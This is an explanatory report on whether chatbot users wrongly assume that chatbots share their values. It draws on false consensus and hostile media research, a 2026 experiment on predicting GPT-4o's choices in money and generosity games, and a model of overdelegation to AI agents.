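# Do users wrongly assume that chatbots share their political and moral values?

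## What it means to assume that a chatbot shares your values

People who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini often form an impression of where the chatbot stands on a political or moral question. That impression may be accurate, but it may also partly reflect the user's own views. Psychologists have documented since the 1930s that people tend to start from their own views when they guess what others think. Whether people do the same with chatbots is a newer question, and the evidence is uneven. The direct evidence that they do comes from a 2025 experiment in which people predicted a chatbot's choices about money, risk and generosity. The findings on politics are mixed. The further claim that such misjudgements distort how companies train their models rests mostly on inference.

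Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about politics vary widely. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, 8% of US adults in a Pew Research survey and 40% in one from NCoC and the Carter Center had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. Those figures may leave out people who only read the AI summaries above search results, which 65% of Americans report seeing at least sometimes.

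Suppose one such user, Maria, thinks her state should raise its minimum wage, and she asks a chatbot whether it should. The chatbot writes two paragraphs about the gains in pay and two about the jobs that employers might cut, and it makes no recommendation. Maria still has the sense afterward that the chatbot mostly favors the increase.

Let *u* be the user's own position, *p* the position she attributes to the chatbot, and *m* the position that the chatbot's answers show, all on a scale from −3 (firmly against a rise) to +3 (firmly for it). Suppose Maria is at *u* = +2, careful readers from both sides score the answer at *m* = 0, and she places the chatbot at *p* = +1. Her guess is wrong in the direction of her own position. In this report, users wrongly assume that a chatbot shares their values when *p* − *m* is not zero and has the same sign as *u* − *m*.

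Perceived alignment is the closeness of *p* to *u*, meaning how far Maria believes the chatbot's expressed values match her own. Actual alignment is the closeness of *m* to *u*. "Expressed values" are only the positions and priorities that show in the chatbot's answers, and the term doesn't imply that the program believes anything. Because answers vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next, *m* has to be an average over many answers. If a chatbot adapts to its user, Maria's *m* may also differ from her neighbour's.

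It is hard to infer the cause of an error from one user. Maria may have skimmed the paragraphs about jobs. But suppose her neighbour Paul, at *u* = −2, reads the same answer and reports *p* = −1. Because *m* is the same for both readers and only *u* differs, the difference between their reports suggests projection, which means using one's own views or preferences as a guide to someone else's, or to a chatbot's. If Paul had also reported +1, both would have misread the answer in the same way, and their politics would not explain the error.

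### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave the best-known demonstration of projection between people in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. They recruited 80 Stanford undergraduates for a study of "communication techniques" and asked each to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still receive their credit. Each student privately chose whether to agree, then estimated what percentage of students would agree. The 48 who agreed estimated 62.2% on average, and the 32 who refused estimated 33.0%. Another 104 students only read a description of the request and said what they would do. Their estimates were similar, with an average of 61.4% among those who said they would agree and 30.4% among those who said they would refuse.

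People often take "false consensus effect" to mean that everyone overestimates how many others are like them, and *False Consensus Effect*, a textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines it that way. The original definition is relative: people who hold a view or make a choice estimate it to be more common than people who reject it do. The difference matters in the sandwich-board study, where 70% of the students asked to wear "Eat at Joe's" agreed. Those who agreed guessed that 60.8% would, and those who refused guessed 43.3%. The students who agreed underestimated how many others would, but they still showed the effect because they guessed higher than those who refused.

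Early results for political opinions were mixed. In another of their four studies, Ross and colleagues had 80 students describe themselves on a list of traits and views and estimate how "college students in general" would divide. Supporters of the women's liberation movement estimated that 57.3% of students supported it, while the other students estimated 33.4%. But students who placed themselves left of centre estimated that 59.7% of students were left of centre, nearly the same as the 58.0% estimated by those who did not, perhaps because the general leaning of a campus is easy to see. A story about a referendum on money for space exploration also produced a gap, but it was about 9 points, compared with 18 to 22 for three stories about everyday choices. Later work has given the effect more support. Zubrod and colleagues cite a 1985 meta-analysis of 23 studies and 115 tests that found a moderate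 effect, and a 2024 study in which lobbyists' and journalists' perceptions of public opinion followed their own opinions.

Several mechanisms could produce such a gap. People mix with others who resemble them, so they see a skewed sample of people. They can more easily imagine the choice they would make than the alternative. They may also want their choices to look normal. Ross and colleagues gave particular attention to ambiguity: a person who hears a sketchy description fills in the missing details, then uses them to answer both for herself and for everyone else. A student who pictured jeering classmates would refuse the sign and expect others to refuse it. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports an experiment that supports this account. Participants who got a general version of a question, which left more room for interpretation, showed a larger effect than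 those who got a specific version. If that result carries over to chatbots, people should project more when asked whether a chatbot shares their values than when asked whether it shares their view of one tax or one law.

### When one's own view is good evidence

Robyn Dawes, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued from 1989 onwards that the gap between the two groups of students does not prove that anyone made a mistake. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) restates the argument using a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportion. One person draws a blue chip and another draws a red one. Their best estimates of the share of blue chips should then differ. If they did not, a single draw would carry no information, and neither would the next, so even a sample of 100,000 chips would carry none. A student's own decision about the sandwich board is likewise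 a draw from the population of Stanford students. It is a small sample, but so is any other student's decision, and nobody thinks it foolish to learn from that.

Probability theory also gives the size of the gap that this reasoning justifies. Suppose that a student starts with no idea what share of students would wear the sign, so that every share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After she observes *k* agreements among *n* people, her best estimate of the share is

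(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The estimate is 1/2 when a student has observed nobody. If she counts herself as the only observation, it is 2/3 if she would agree and 1/3 if she would refuse. Two students who reason perfectly can therefore differ by 33 points, which is more than the 29-point difference in the sandwich-board study.

Using one's own views to predict other people's can also improve accuracy. In *The False Consensus Effect and Overconfidence*, Dawes and Mulford (1996) found that the more people believed a majority to be like them, the more accurately they predicted other people's responses. In one test that Dawes describes, Oregon students guessed how most Berkeley students had answered items from a personality questionnaire. Their guesses tended to be quite accurate when they matched the guesser's own answer and had no accuracy when they differed.

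But the same formula also shows when projection becomes an error. As *n* grows, any one observation, including one's own, should count for less. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, had 222 students read about the Stanford experiment and estimate how many participants had agreed. The students then revised their estimates as they heard about one, three and finally twenty randomly chosen participants, all of whom had agreed. At first, students who said they would have worn the sign gave estimates 19.76 points higher than those who said they would not. After twenty participants who all agreed, the formula gives a gap of 4.55 points (the difference between 21/22 and 20/22). The actual gap was still 14.89 points, and the drop was too small to be statistically reliable.

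In a second experiment with a simpler comparison, Krueger and Clement asked 97 students whether criticism or scolding hurt them terribly and how many people would say so, then showed them the answer of one other person, supposedly drawn at random. That answer is as informative about people in general as the student's own. But the student's own answer shifted the final estimates by 21 points, and the stranger's by fewer than 10. The students expected the stranger's estimate to be skewed towards the stranger's own answer, but they did not change their own estimates. In a third experiment, the researchers explained the bias to some students in advance and showed some the true percentage after every guess, but neither measure removed the bias. When the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the accuracy of the estimates fell from modest to almost nothing,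 which gave Dawes's argument some support.

Dawes accepted that giving one's own response more weight than another person's is a real error. How persistent the error is remains in dispute. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears* (2000), Engelmann and Strobel paid participants for accurate estimates of what others in a group of sixteen had chosen. In the rounds where participants saw some of the others' choices, they found no false consensus effect, and overall people gave their own choices too little weight. The effect returned in their later paper, *The False Consensus Effect* (2004), when participants had to make a small effort to retrieve the same information. Krueger and Clement's students had the information in plain view, so effort cannot fully explain the effect. Those students were not paid for accuracy, which may be part of the explanation.

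### From a population to a chatbot

Dawes's defence applies when a person judges a population she belongs to, or a stranger chosen at random from it. If Maria favours a higher minimum wage and knows nothing else about opinion in her state, her best estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen resident also favours one is 2/3. But a chatbot is a single system that a company built and adjusted, not a randomly chosen resident of Maria's state.

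It is not wholly unconnected with them either. Developers train chatbots on an enormous quantity of human writing, so what people think has some bearing on what a chatbot answers. Call the strength of that connection *w*: the chance that, on the question at hand, the chatbot answers as a randomly chosen resident would. With the remaining chance, 1 − *w*, its position comes from something that Maria's opinion tells her nothing about, such as a company's rules for contested topics, and is equally likely to fall on either side. Maria's justified estimate that the chatbot favours the rise is then

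2*w*/3 + (1 − *w*)/2,

and Paul's is *w*/3 + (1 − *w*)/2. The two differ by *w*/3. If *w* is 1, the full gap of 33 points is reasonable. If *w* is 0.3, a value picked only for illustration, Maria should say 55% and Paul 45%, and a gap of 30 points between people like them would be three times what the evidence allows. Nobody knows the right value of *w*, and it surely changes with the topic. But the direction is clear enough: the weaker the tie between the chatbot and the user's own population, the less projection Dawes's argument can excuse.

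People's own answers can even be negatively related to the answers they are trying to predict. Dawes mentions a study in which consumers who predicted the answers to a consumer survey gave their own answers too little weight. This was not true of business students who attempted the task, because their answers were negatively related to the consumers' answers. A user whose opinions conflict with most of a model's training material, or with what its developers rewarded, is in the same position as the business students. For that user, projecting their own opinions onto the chatbot is worse than having no guide.

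Personalisation, however, can make a user's own view decent evidence of what a chatbot will tell her. If the chatbot has inferred Maria's politics from earlier conversations and shifts its answers towards her views, *m* varies with *u*. A study that compares users' beliefs with one fixed *m* would then count some correct beliefs as mistakes.

Another difference from the sandwich board is that Maria can take a minute to ask the chatbot again, or ask it to argue for the other side, whereas she cannot easily poll her state. Engelmann and Strobel's results give some reason to doubt that many users will do so.

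### Using oneself as a model for things that are not human

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that three conditions make people more likely to anthropomorphize, or treat non-human things as if they were human: knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit the thing; the person wants to explain or predict what it will do; and the person wants company. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, a plain account of the theory from the business school where Epley works, reports that a few human touches, such as eyes or a voice, can be enough to trigger anthropomorphism. A program that replies in fluent sentences and calls itself "I" would seem to meet the first condition easily, though the theory was not based on such programs.

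Users can predict a chatbot's choices from what they know about people in general or from what they know about themselves, and the two lead to different mistakes. In anthropomorphic projection, a user wrongly expects the chatbot to choose as the average human does, which can mislead Maria and Paul in the same way. In self-projection, the prediction varies with the user's own preference, so Maria and Paul expect different choices from the same chatbot. Only self-projection makes people on opposite sides each believe that the chatbot agrees with them.

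Research on religion provides evidence that people use their own views to infer those of a nonhuman mind. In *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009), people gave their own views on important social and ethical issues and estimated the views of God and of other people. Across four studies, some with nationally representative samples, their own views correlated more strongly with the views they attributed to God than with those they attributed to other people. This could be because believers adopt the views they think God holds, so the researchers also changed people's opinions experimentally. People's estimates of God's beliefs shifted along with their own opinions.

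The parallel with chatbots is only suggestive. God's opinions provide no *m* to compare with the estimates, so the study can show egocentric reasoning but not error. Believers also have their own reasons for wanting God to agree with them. Chatbot users, by contrast, can read the chatbot's answers, which may correct a first guess or lead to a different mistake.

### The contrast effect

That different mistake is the contrast effect, in which people see a source as further from their own side than it is. Maria would make it if she read the balanced answer as an argument against the minimum wage and reported *p* = −1.

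In a classic study of television news, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of network coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon. Of these students, 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral. Each side thought the broadcasts favoured the other. On a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), the pro-Israeli students rated the programmes at 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students at 6.7. They also disagreed about the content of the broadcasts. The pro-Israeli students judged 57% of the references to Israel unfavourable and 16% favourable, while the pro-Arab students judged 26% unfavourable and 42% favourable.

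Two processes could explain this, and Vallone and colleagues found signs of both. Partisans may perceive or remember the content differently, which is an error about *m*. Or they may agree on the content but disagree about what fair coverage would have been, which involves no error about *m*. A viewer who is sure that the facts favour one side, for example, will think a broadcast that gives both sides equal time is biased. Asking users whether a chatbot is "biased" therefore may not measure the same thing as asking where it stands, because a user can call an answer slanted while placing it exactly where neutral judges would. The neutral students rated the coverage at 3.8, much closer to the pro-Israeli rating than to the pro-Arab one. But the study had no independent measure of the coverage's slant, so we cannot tell from it how much of the error came from each side.

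The effect also does not always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% of them called the media generally fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate newspaper and magazine articles and found no general tendency to see them as hostile. Few of these participants felt strongly about either man, and most had lost interest in the campaign by then. This result led the researchers to look for a more heated conflict.

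The two kinds of experiment also set people different tasks. The students with the sandwich boards guessed at the choices of people they had not observed, while the students in front of the television judged material they had just seen, on a subject many of them cared about deeply. Chatbot users can do either task. They can predict what a chatbot would say about the minimum wage, or read its answer and judge which way it leans. If the human cases are a guide, projection should be stronger in predictions and among lukewarm users, and contrast should be stronger when committed partisans rate actual answers. This is a conjecture that needs to be tested in experiments on chatbots.

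### Where human feedback comes in

Developers train and evaluate chatbots using human feedback, which consists of judgements of answers by raters or ordinary users. Often, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score each answer. The difference between two answers' scores is meant to predict how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

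Training on human ratings usually records which answer a rater chose but not why. Suppose Maria, a rater, picks an answer partly because she thinks it agrees with her. Her choice looks the same in the data whether she read the answer correctly or read her own opinion into it, and the reward model learns from it either way. If Paul holds opposing views and also reads them into the answer, both may reward the same even-handed answer because each thinks it takes their side. If both see it as hostile, they may both mark it down. How often raters do either can only be inferred so far, since most of the relevant experiments studied people who were predicting or judging a chatbot, not training one.

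## People predicting a chatbot's choices about money, risk and generosity

Early experiments on what people expect from chatbots were about ability rather than values. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how a language model had answered one test question and asked how likely it was to get another one right. They collected 18,972 such judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change anyone's expectations about the other, but a small language model could predict when people would generalise. In situations where mistakes have serious consequences, seeing a few answers was enough to make people overconfident about the largest models.

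Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, came closer to studying projection by paying people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve school maths problems. ChatGPT 3.5, the version they tested, got 82% of 414 problems right, and its failures were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder, though the effect was about half as strong as among participants who predicted a randomly chosen human. In another experiment, 34% of participants who saw an AI with a name and a typewriter effect ended up giving it every kind of task, including the kind that people did better. Among participants who saw the same AI as a neutral "black box", 15% did so.

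A maths problem has a correct answer, so participants' own tastes have little effect on their predictions. These experiments could show that people treat a chatbot as a typical human, but not that they treat it as a copy of themselves.

### Nine choices and ten predictions

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied predictions about choices that have no correct answer. In January 2025 the researchers recruited 300 US residents through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each participant made nine choices involving tokens worth a tenth of a cent, then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen in the same nine situations and in one new one.

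Two of the choices were bets. Participants could stake any part of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of getting back three times the stake, and any part of 200 tokens on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake. A third choice, about patience, was how large a payment in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. Four were versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger who has no say. The sum was 300 tokens in one version and 100 in the other three. In one of the 100-token versions the stranger received two tokens for each one given, and in another the stranger received half a token.

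The last two choices depended on what other people would do. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The other was a "beauty contest", in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

Before making their predictions, participants read the exact instruction that the researchers had given to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. It described the model as "a powerful decision-making agent and a helpful assistant", and added that the user was busy, needed an answer in exactly the requested format and might receive tokens depending on that answer. It contained nothing about the user's tastes, so the number to predict for each task was the same for all 300 participants. A prediction within 10% of the model's average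 answer earned 100 tokens, or ten cents. Participants received no feedback on their accuracy while making their predictions.

The researchers had GPT-4o answer without writing out any reasoning. They recorded the probability of each possible answer, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

Their preregistration, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), also set out two hypotheses before data collection. The first, anthropomorphic projection, is that people's average predictions will be closer to average human behaviour than to the AI's. The second, self-projection, is that individual predictions will rise and fall with the participant's own choices.

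### Expecting the chatbot to choose like people

To test for anthropomorphic projection, He and colleagues calculated what they call relative prediction accuracy. If *X* is the average choice people made for themselves, *Y* is the model's average choice and *P* is people's average prediction of it, the formula is

1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|).

The result is 1 if the average prediction matches the model's choice, 0 if it matches the average human choice, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both.

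In the dictator game with 100 tokens, people gave away 27.27 on average and predicted that the chatbot would give 31.68. GPT-4o gave 48.94. The average prediction was therefore 4.41 tokens away from what people gave and 17.26 away from what GPT-4o gave. It covered only about a fifth of the distance between the two, which is a relative prediction accuracy of 0.20.

That was the best result of the nine:

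| Task | Average human choice | Average prediction | GPT-4o's average choice | Relative prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 | 0.154 |
| Bet from 200 tokens | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 | 0.161 |
| Payment in 60 days worth 150 tokens in 30 | 300.48 | 282.26 | 174.85 | 0.145 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 | 0.204 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80.36 | 90.38 | 142.61 | 0.161 |
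| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 | 0.105 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved | 27.89 | 29.70 | 38.59 | 0.170 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 | 0.130 |
| Number in the beauty contest | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 | 0.078 |

The values range from 0.08 to 0.20, and the 95% confidence interval for every task is below 0.5. As a group, participants expected GPT-4o to behave much more like people than it did.

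The formula uses distances and ignores direction, so the first row looks like the others even though its predictions were worse. GPT-4o bet far less than people did, but participants predicted that it would bet slightly more than people did.

A low value also doesn't prove that people were thinking about humans. Average predictions of 51% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and 49 in the beauty contest are close to the middle of the scale, where guesses would also average out if participants had no idea. The dictator games are better evidence because anyone who guessed the middle, predicting that GPT-4o would give away 50 of its 100 tokens, would have earned the bonus. Uninformed guessing therefore can't explain most of the shift towards roughly 30, and the obvious explanation is what people themselves would give.

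### Expecting the chatbot to choose like oneself

The averages cannot reveal self-projection. If generous people guess too high and stingy people guess too low, the two errors may cancel out. For each task, He and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line relating each participant's prediction to that participant's own choice:

prediction = constant + ρ × (own choice − average human choice).

The slope, ρ, is how much the prediction rises when a participant's own choice is one token higher. GPT-4o's answer was the same for everyone, so ρ would be zero if people ignored their own preferences when predicting it. The slope was positive and statistically significant at the 1% level in all nine tasks, ranging from 0.149 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.493 in the dictator game with doubled gifts.

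In the dictator game with 100 tokens, ρ was 0.347, so a participant who gave away 50 tokens more than another would predict, on average, that the AI would give about 17 tokens more (0.347 × 50 = 17.35). In the prisoner's dilemma, where participants chose whether or not to cooperate, the slope means that cooperators' predictions of the model's cooperation rate were about 15 percentage points higher than defectors' predictions. This is the same kind of comparison as in the sandwich-board study.

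Suppose Maria gave away 50 tokens and Paul gave nothing. On the fitted line, Maria would predict that GPT-4o will give about 40 tokens, and Paul would predict about 22. The true figure was 49. As one would expect, Paul thinks the chatbot is closer to him than it is. Maria underestimates how well it agrees with her, even though its choice was almost identical to hers, because her guess is also pulled down towards what most people give. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, summarised the study by saying that people may overestimate how far AI will make the choice they want it to make. That fairly describes the participants who gave little, who accounted for most of the problem, but not those who, like Maria, gave a lot.

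Participants' own choices explained only 8% to 25% of the variation in their predictions, depending on the task, so two people with the same preferences could still make very different guesses.

He and colleagues combine the two kinds of projection in one model. With the terms rearranged, it makes each prediction a weighted average of three numbers:

prediction = ρ × (own choice) + *r* × (chatbot's choice) + (1 − ρ − *r*) × (average human choice).

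A person with accurate beliefs would have *r* = 1 and ρ = 0. Relative prediction accuracy is an estimate of *r* if *r* is between 0 and 1, which is why the bet from 100 tokens fits the model badly. In the dictator game with 100 tokens, the estimated weights are about 0.35 on the participant's own gift, 0.20 on GPT-4o's actual gift and 0.45 on people's average gift.

### Checking other explanations

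Every participant chose before predicting, so the slopes might reflect memory rather than projection. Someone who had just typed "30" might type it again, or start from it and adjust too little. The tenth prediction, meant to test this, was how much GPT-4o would give away from 200 tokens, a choice participants had not made themselves.

Participants' gifts in the other dictator games still predicted their answers. For each extra token they had given away from 100, they expected the model to give 0.85 tokens more from 200, or about 0.42 when both gifts are expressed as a share of the total. Gifts in the 100-token game explained 18% of the variation in predictions for the new task, compared with 4% for one of the participants' bets and less than 1% for the other. He and colleagues take this as a sign that people project a trait, such as their own generosity, and not only a particular number.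 The result rules out simple repetition, but it is weaker evidence against anchoring on a fraction, since a participant who remembered giving away "about a quarter" could apply that to any sum. An experiment in which half the participants predicted the model's choices before making their own would settle this.

The slopes might also understate self-projection. People sometimes choose hastily, so their choices are a noisy measure of their preferences, and this noise flattens the fitted line. To correct for it, He and colleagues used each participant's choices in related tasks to isolate the stable part of the preference. They used each bet to correct the other, and the other three dictator games to correct each dictator game. All six slopes they could correct this way rose. For example, the slope rose from 0.347 to 0.414 for the dictator game with 100 tokens and from 0.368 to 0.492 for the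 smaller bet. The method assumes that the related choices affect the prediction only through the underlying preference, and a statistical test cast doubt on that assumption for one task, the dictator game with doubled gifts.

People use what they know about humans in general, as well as what they know about themselves, to predict a chatbot's choices. The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that people know roughly what the chatbot would do and just shade their answers towards what they would do themselves. In that case the average human choice would have no weight, and ρ and *r* would add up to 1. The sums were between 0.28 and 0.60, and no confidence interval reached 1. The corrected slopes bring the sums closer to 1, with an upper confidence limit of 0.98 for the dictator game with halved gifts, but the conclusion still holds.

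People more familiar with AI did not clearly project less. The typical participant reported using generative AI on two days a week, and those who used it at least that often had a slope only 0.056 lower than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paying for a subscription made no difference. People who had tried a text chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude projected slightly more than those who had not, by 0.08. Experienced users' predictions were also no more accurate. These comparisons are between different people at one moment, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the same person used chatbots for several years and found out when they had guessed wrong.

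Participants projected their own choices onto the chatbot slightly less when they took longer to make a prediction. The slope was about 0.06 lower when they spent more than the median time, while most slopes were around 0.4.

The researchers recorded whether participants copied text from the page, and the 11% who did had errors about 15% smaller than everyone else's. Some of them may have pasted the question into a chatbot, which is the most reliable method and one available to any real user. Excluding everyone who copied text brought average predictions even closer to human behaviour and hardly changed the slopes.

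### Which chatbot?

Participants did not know that they were predicting GPT-4o, because the instructions mentioned only "an AI chatbot". To see how much the choice of model mattered, He and colleagues put the same questions to three other commercial models, and the answers varied widely. In the dictator game with 100 tokens, GPT-4o gave away 49, GPT-4o-mini 31, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none.

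The participants' average prediction of 31.68 was therefore almost perfect for GPT-4o-mini (relative prediction accuracy 0.94). They also predicted Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation well (0.88). But average predictions were closer to the model's choice than to the human choice in only five of the 27 comparisons with the three additional models, and in none of the nine with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These results somewhat weaken the case for anthropomorphic projection. A participant who pictured some other chatbot may have had a reasonable idea of what it would do. And if four models' answers to the same question can range from 0 to 89 tokens, no general belief about "AI" could have been right for all of them.

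The evidence for self-projection is not affected, because the calculation of ρ does not use the model's answer. The same 300 predictions would produce the same nine slopes if GPT-4o were replaced with any other system that gives everyone the same answer. This is the main reason He and colleagues expect self-projection to outlast particular models. When people with different preferences predict the same answer, and each leans towards their own preference, they cannot all be right, however well designed the chatbot is. Anthropomorphic projection, by contrast, produces errors only where the model and the average person differ, and a newer model may differ less.

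Expecting a chatbot to choose as people do may already be close to correct for some questions, such as which of two lives is preferable. Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. To allow for such similarity, He and colleagues agreed in advance to drop any task in which the model's average was within 0.1 standard deviations of the human average, but GPT-4o's average was never that close.

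Still, the argument for persistence shows only that self-projection would remain an error if people kept doing it. Whether they will is one of the open questions He and colleagues list.

### Predicting other people instead

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of the other participants instead of a chatbot's. The slopes were again positive in every task, from 0.223 to 0.590. Across the nine tasks, the slope for the chatbot averaged 0.87 times the slope for people, with ratios from 0.63 to 1.24. People seem to rely on their own choices almost as much when predicting a chatbot's choices as when predicting other people's.

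Similar slopes do not mean similar mistakes, since Dawes's defence of projection covers guesses about other participants much better than guesses about GPT-4o.

The two groups differed far more in the accuracy of their average predictions. In the dictator game with 100 tokens, the new participants gave 20.13 on average and predicted that others would give 23.93, an error of less than 4 tokens. The first group's prediction of GPT-4o's gift was off by more than 17. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average prediction of how often people would cooperate was within one percentage point of the actual rate, compared with an error of 41 points for GPT-4o. Carelessness or confusing instructions are therefore less likely to explain the errors about GPT-4o. A likelier explanation is that people relied on their sense of how other people behave, which was accurate for people but not for the chatbot.

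The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two versions, and the second group was older (average age 44, compared with 37) and gave away less. Small differences between the slopes may therefore mean nothing, but the age difference is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 41 points versus 1.

### From tokens to values

None of the ten tasks involved a political opinion, and the closest they came to a moral question was generosity towards a stranger. The largest slope was for one of the giving tasks, which may be relevant, but the slopes for the other giving tasks were no larger than those for bets or patience. Participants also guessed how the chatbot would behave from a short instruction, without seeing any of its responses, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage has two paragraphs of text to go on. If people use projection to fill in missing details, as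 Ross and colleagues thought, these participants had more to fill in than chatbot users usually do.

Nobody appears to have published a replication with political or moral questions. The nearest studies use economic games, and they suggest that people don't always treat a chatbot like another human. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports on beauty contests in which the players knew they faced language models. Some chose zero, the number players would reach if everyone reasoned the game through to the end, because they expected the models to choose zero too. Six players attributed this to the models' ability to reason and four to a tendency to cooperate. These are only a few people, but their expectation was quite different from the average guess of 49 in He and colleagues' version.

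*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) examined what people think a chatbot *should* do. The study asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game, and paid them for matching the most common rating. Participants judged offers to be less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did, although the most common response was the same. These ratings don't show how people predict a chatbot will behave, since someone could think that a chatbot ought to share equally and still expect it not to.

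The GPT-4o experiment also had no personalisation. The model knew nothing about the participants, so they had no basis for believing it would share their particular tastes. Commercial chatbots, by contrast, may have months of a user's conversations to draw on. He and colleagues argue that a chatbot will never know all of a user's preferences, and that people could still project the unknown ones onto it, but they cannot test this with their data.

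Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, studied chatbots that had information about the user. Each of their 267 American participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions explaining their preferences. The researchers set up two AI agents for each participant using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received the 13 choices, the other received the written instructions, and both predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs. The first agent was right 74% of the time and the second 71%, compared with 65% for an agent with no information about the participant.

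Personalisation raised actual alignment by a few points, but participants were poor at judging which agent matched their choices better. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent to choose for them, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Participants also thought the difference between the two agents was much larger than it was. Ellis and Huang asked which agent would match participants' choices better and how often each would match, but not what each agent would choose, so their results contain no estimate of ρ and cannot show whether people project less onto a chatbot that has information about them.

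People may project their own views onto chatbots less in politics than in choices about money. Hardly anyone has heard how much GPT-4o gives away in a dictator game, so participants had little to go on except themselves and other people. But many users have heard claims about which way chatbots lean politically, and such clues seem to have reduced projection when the Stanford students judged the politics of their own campus.

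## What overestimated agreement does to the decision to hand a choice over

AI agents can act for their users, for example by making a purchase or sending a donation. A user who wrongly expects an agent to choose as she would may let it act when she would do better to decide for herself. He and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out when this would happen. Participants in their accompanying experiment made choices and predictions but could not hand a choice over, so the excessive delegation described below follows from the model's assumptions rather than from observation.

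### Guess, find out or delegate

Suppose a charity asks Maria for money. Her ideal donation is ω + θ, where θ is her generosity and ω is the charity's effectiveness. Both are measured relative to the average, so θ = 0 means average generosity and ω = 0 means an average charity. If she gives *a*, her loss is the squared difference between *a* and her ideal donation, (*a* − ω − θ)². Maria knows θ, but she doesn't know ω. She knows only how much charities vary in effectiveness, which the standard deviation σω measures.

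Maria can guess, in which case she should treat the charity as average and give θ, for an expected loss of σω². She can also spend time and attention finding out what ω is. She then gives exactly the right amount, and her only loss is *c*, the value of that time and attention. Or she can delegate to an AI, which takes neither. The AI has the value of ω but does not use θ. It gives ω + *b*, where the bias *b* is the gap between its choice and the average person's ideal choice.

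Delegating really costs her (*b* − θ)². But Maria expects the AI to give ω + *rb* + ρθ, because she anticipates only a fraction *r* of its bias and reads a fraction ρ of her own taste into it. The loss she expects is

(*rb* − (1 − ρ)θ)².

If the bias varies from problem to problem and averages zero, the loss Maria expects from delegating is *r*² × (average of *b*²) + (1 − ρ)²θ², while the true loss is the average of *b*² plus θ². She delegates when the loss she expects is smaller than both σω² and *c*. Projection of either kind makes her underestimate the loss, so in this case it can only lead her to delegate more.

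### Users with moderately unusual tastes lose most

To isolate self-projection, He and colleagues assume that the AI has no bias and always does what suits the average person. Let σω = 1, so that the expected loss from guessing is 1, and let ρ = 0.4, which is close to the middle of the nine slopes in their experiment. No comparable figure exists for political or moral choices. The user expects to lose (0.6θ)² by delegating but actually loses θ².

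| Taste θ | Expected loss from delegating | True loss | User delegates when | User should delegate when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | *c* is above 0.09 | *c* is above 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 2.25 | *c* is above 0.81 | never |
| 1.7 | 1.04 | 2.89 | never | never |

At θ = 0.5, delegating is often the right decision for this user, and she loses little by doing it too readily (at most 0.16). *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which uses a more general model, likewise supports handing over particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI if it is accurate enough, but not handing over everything.

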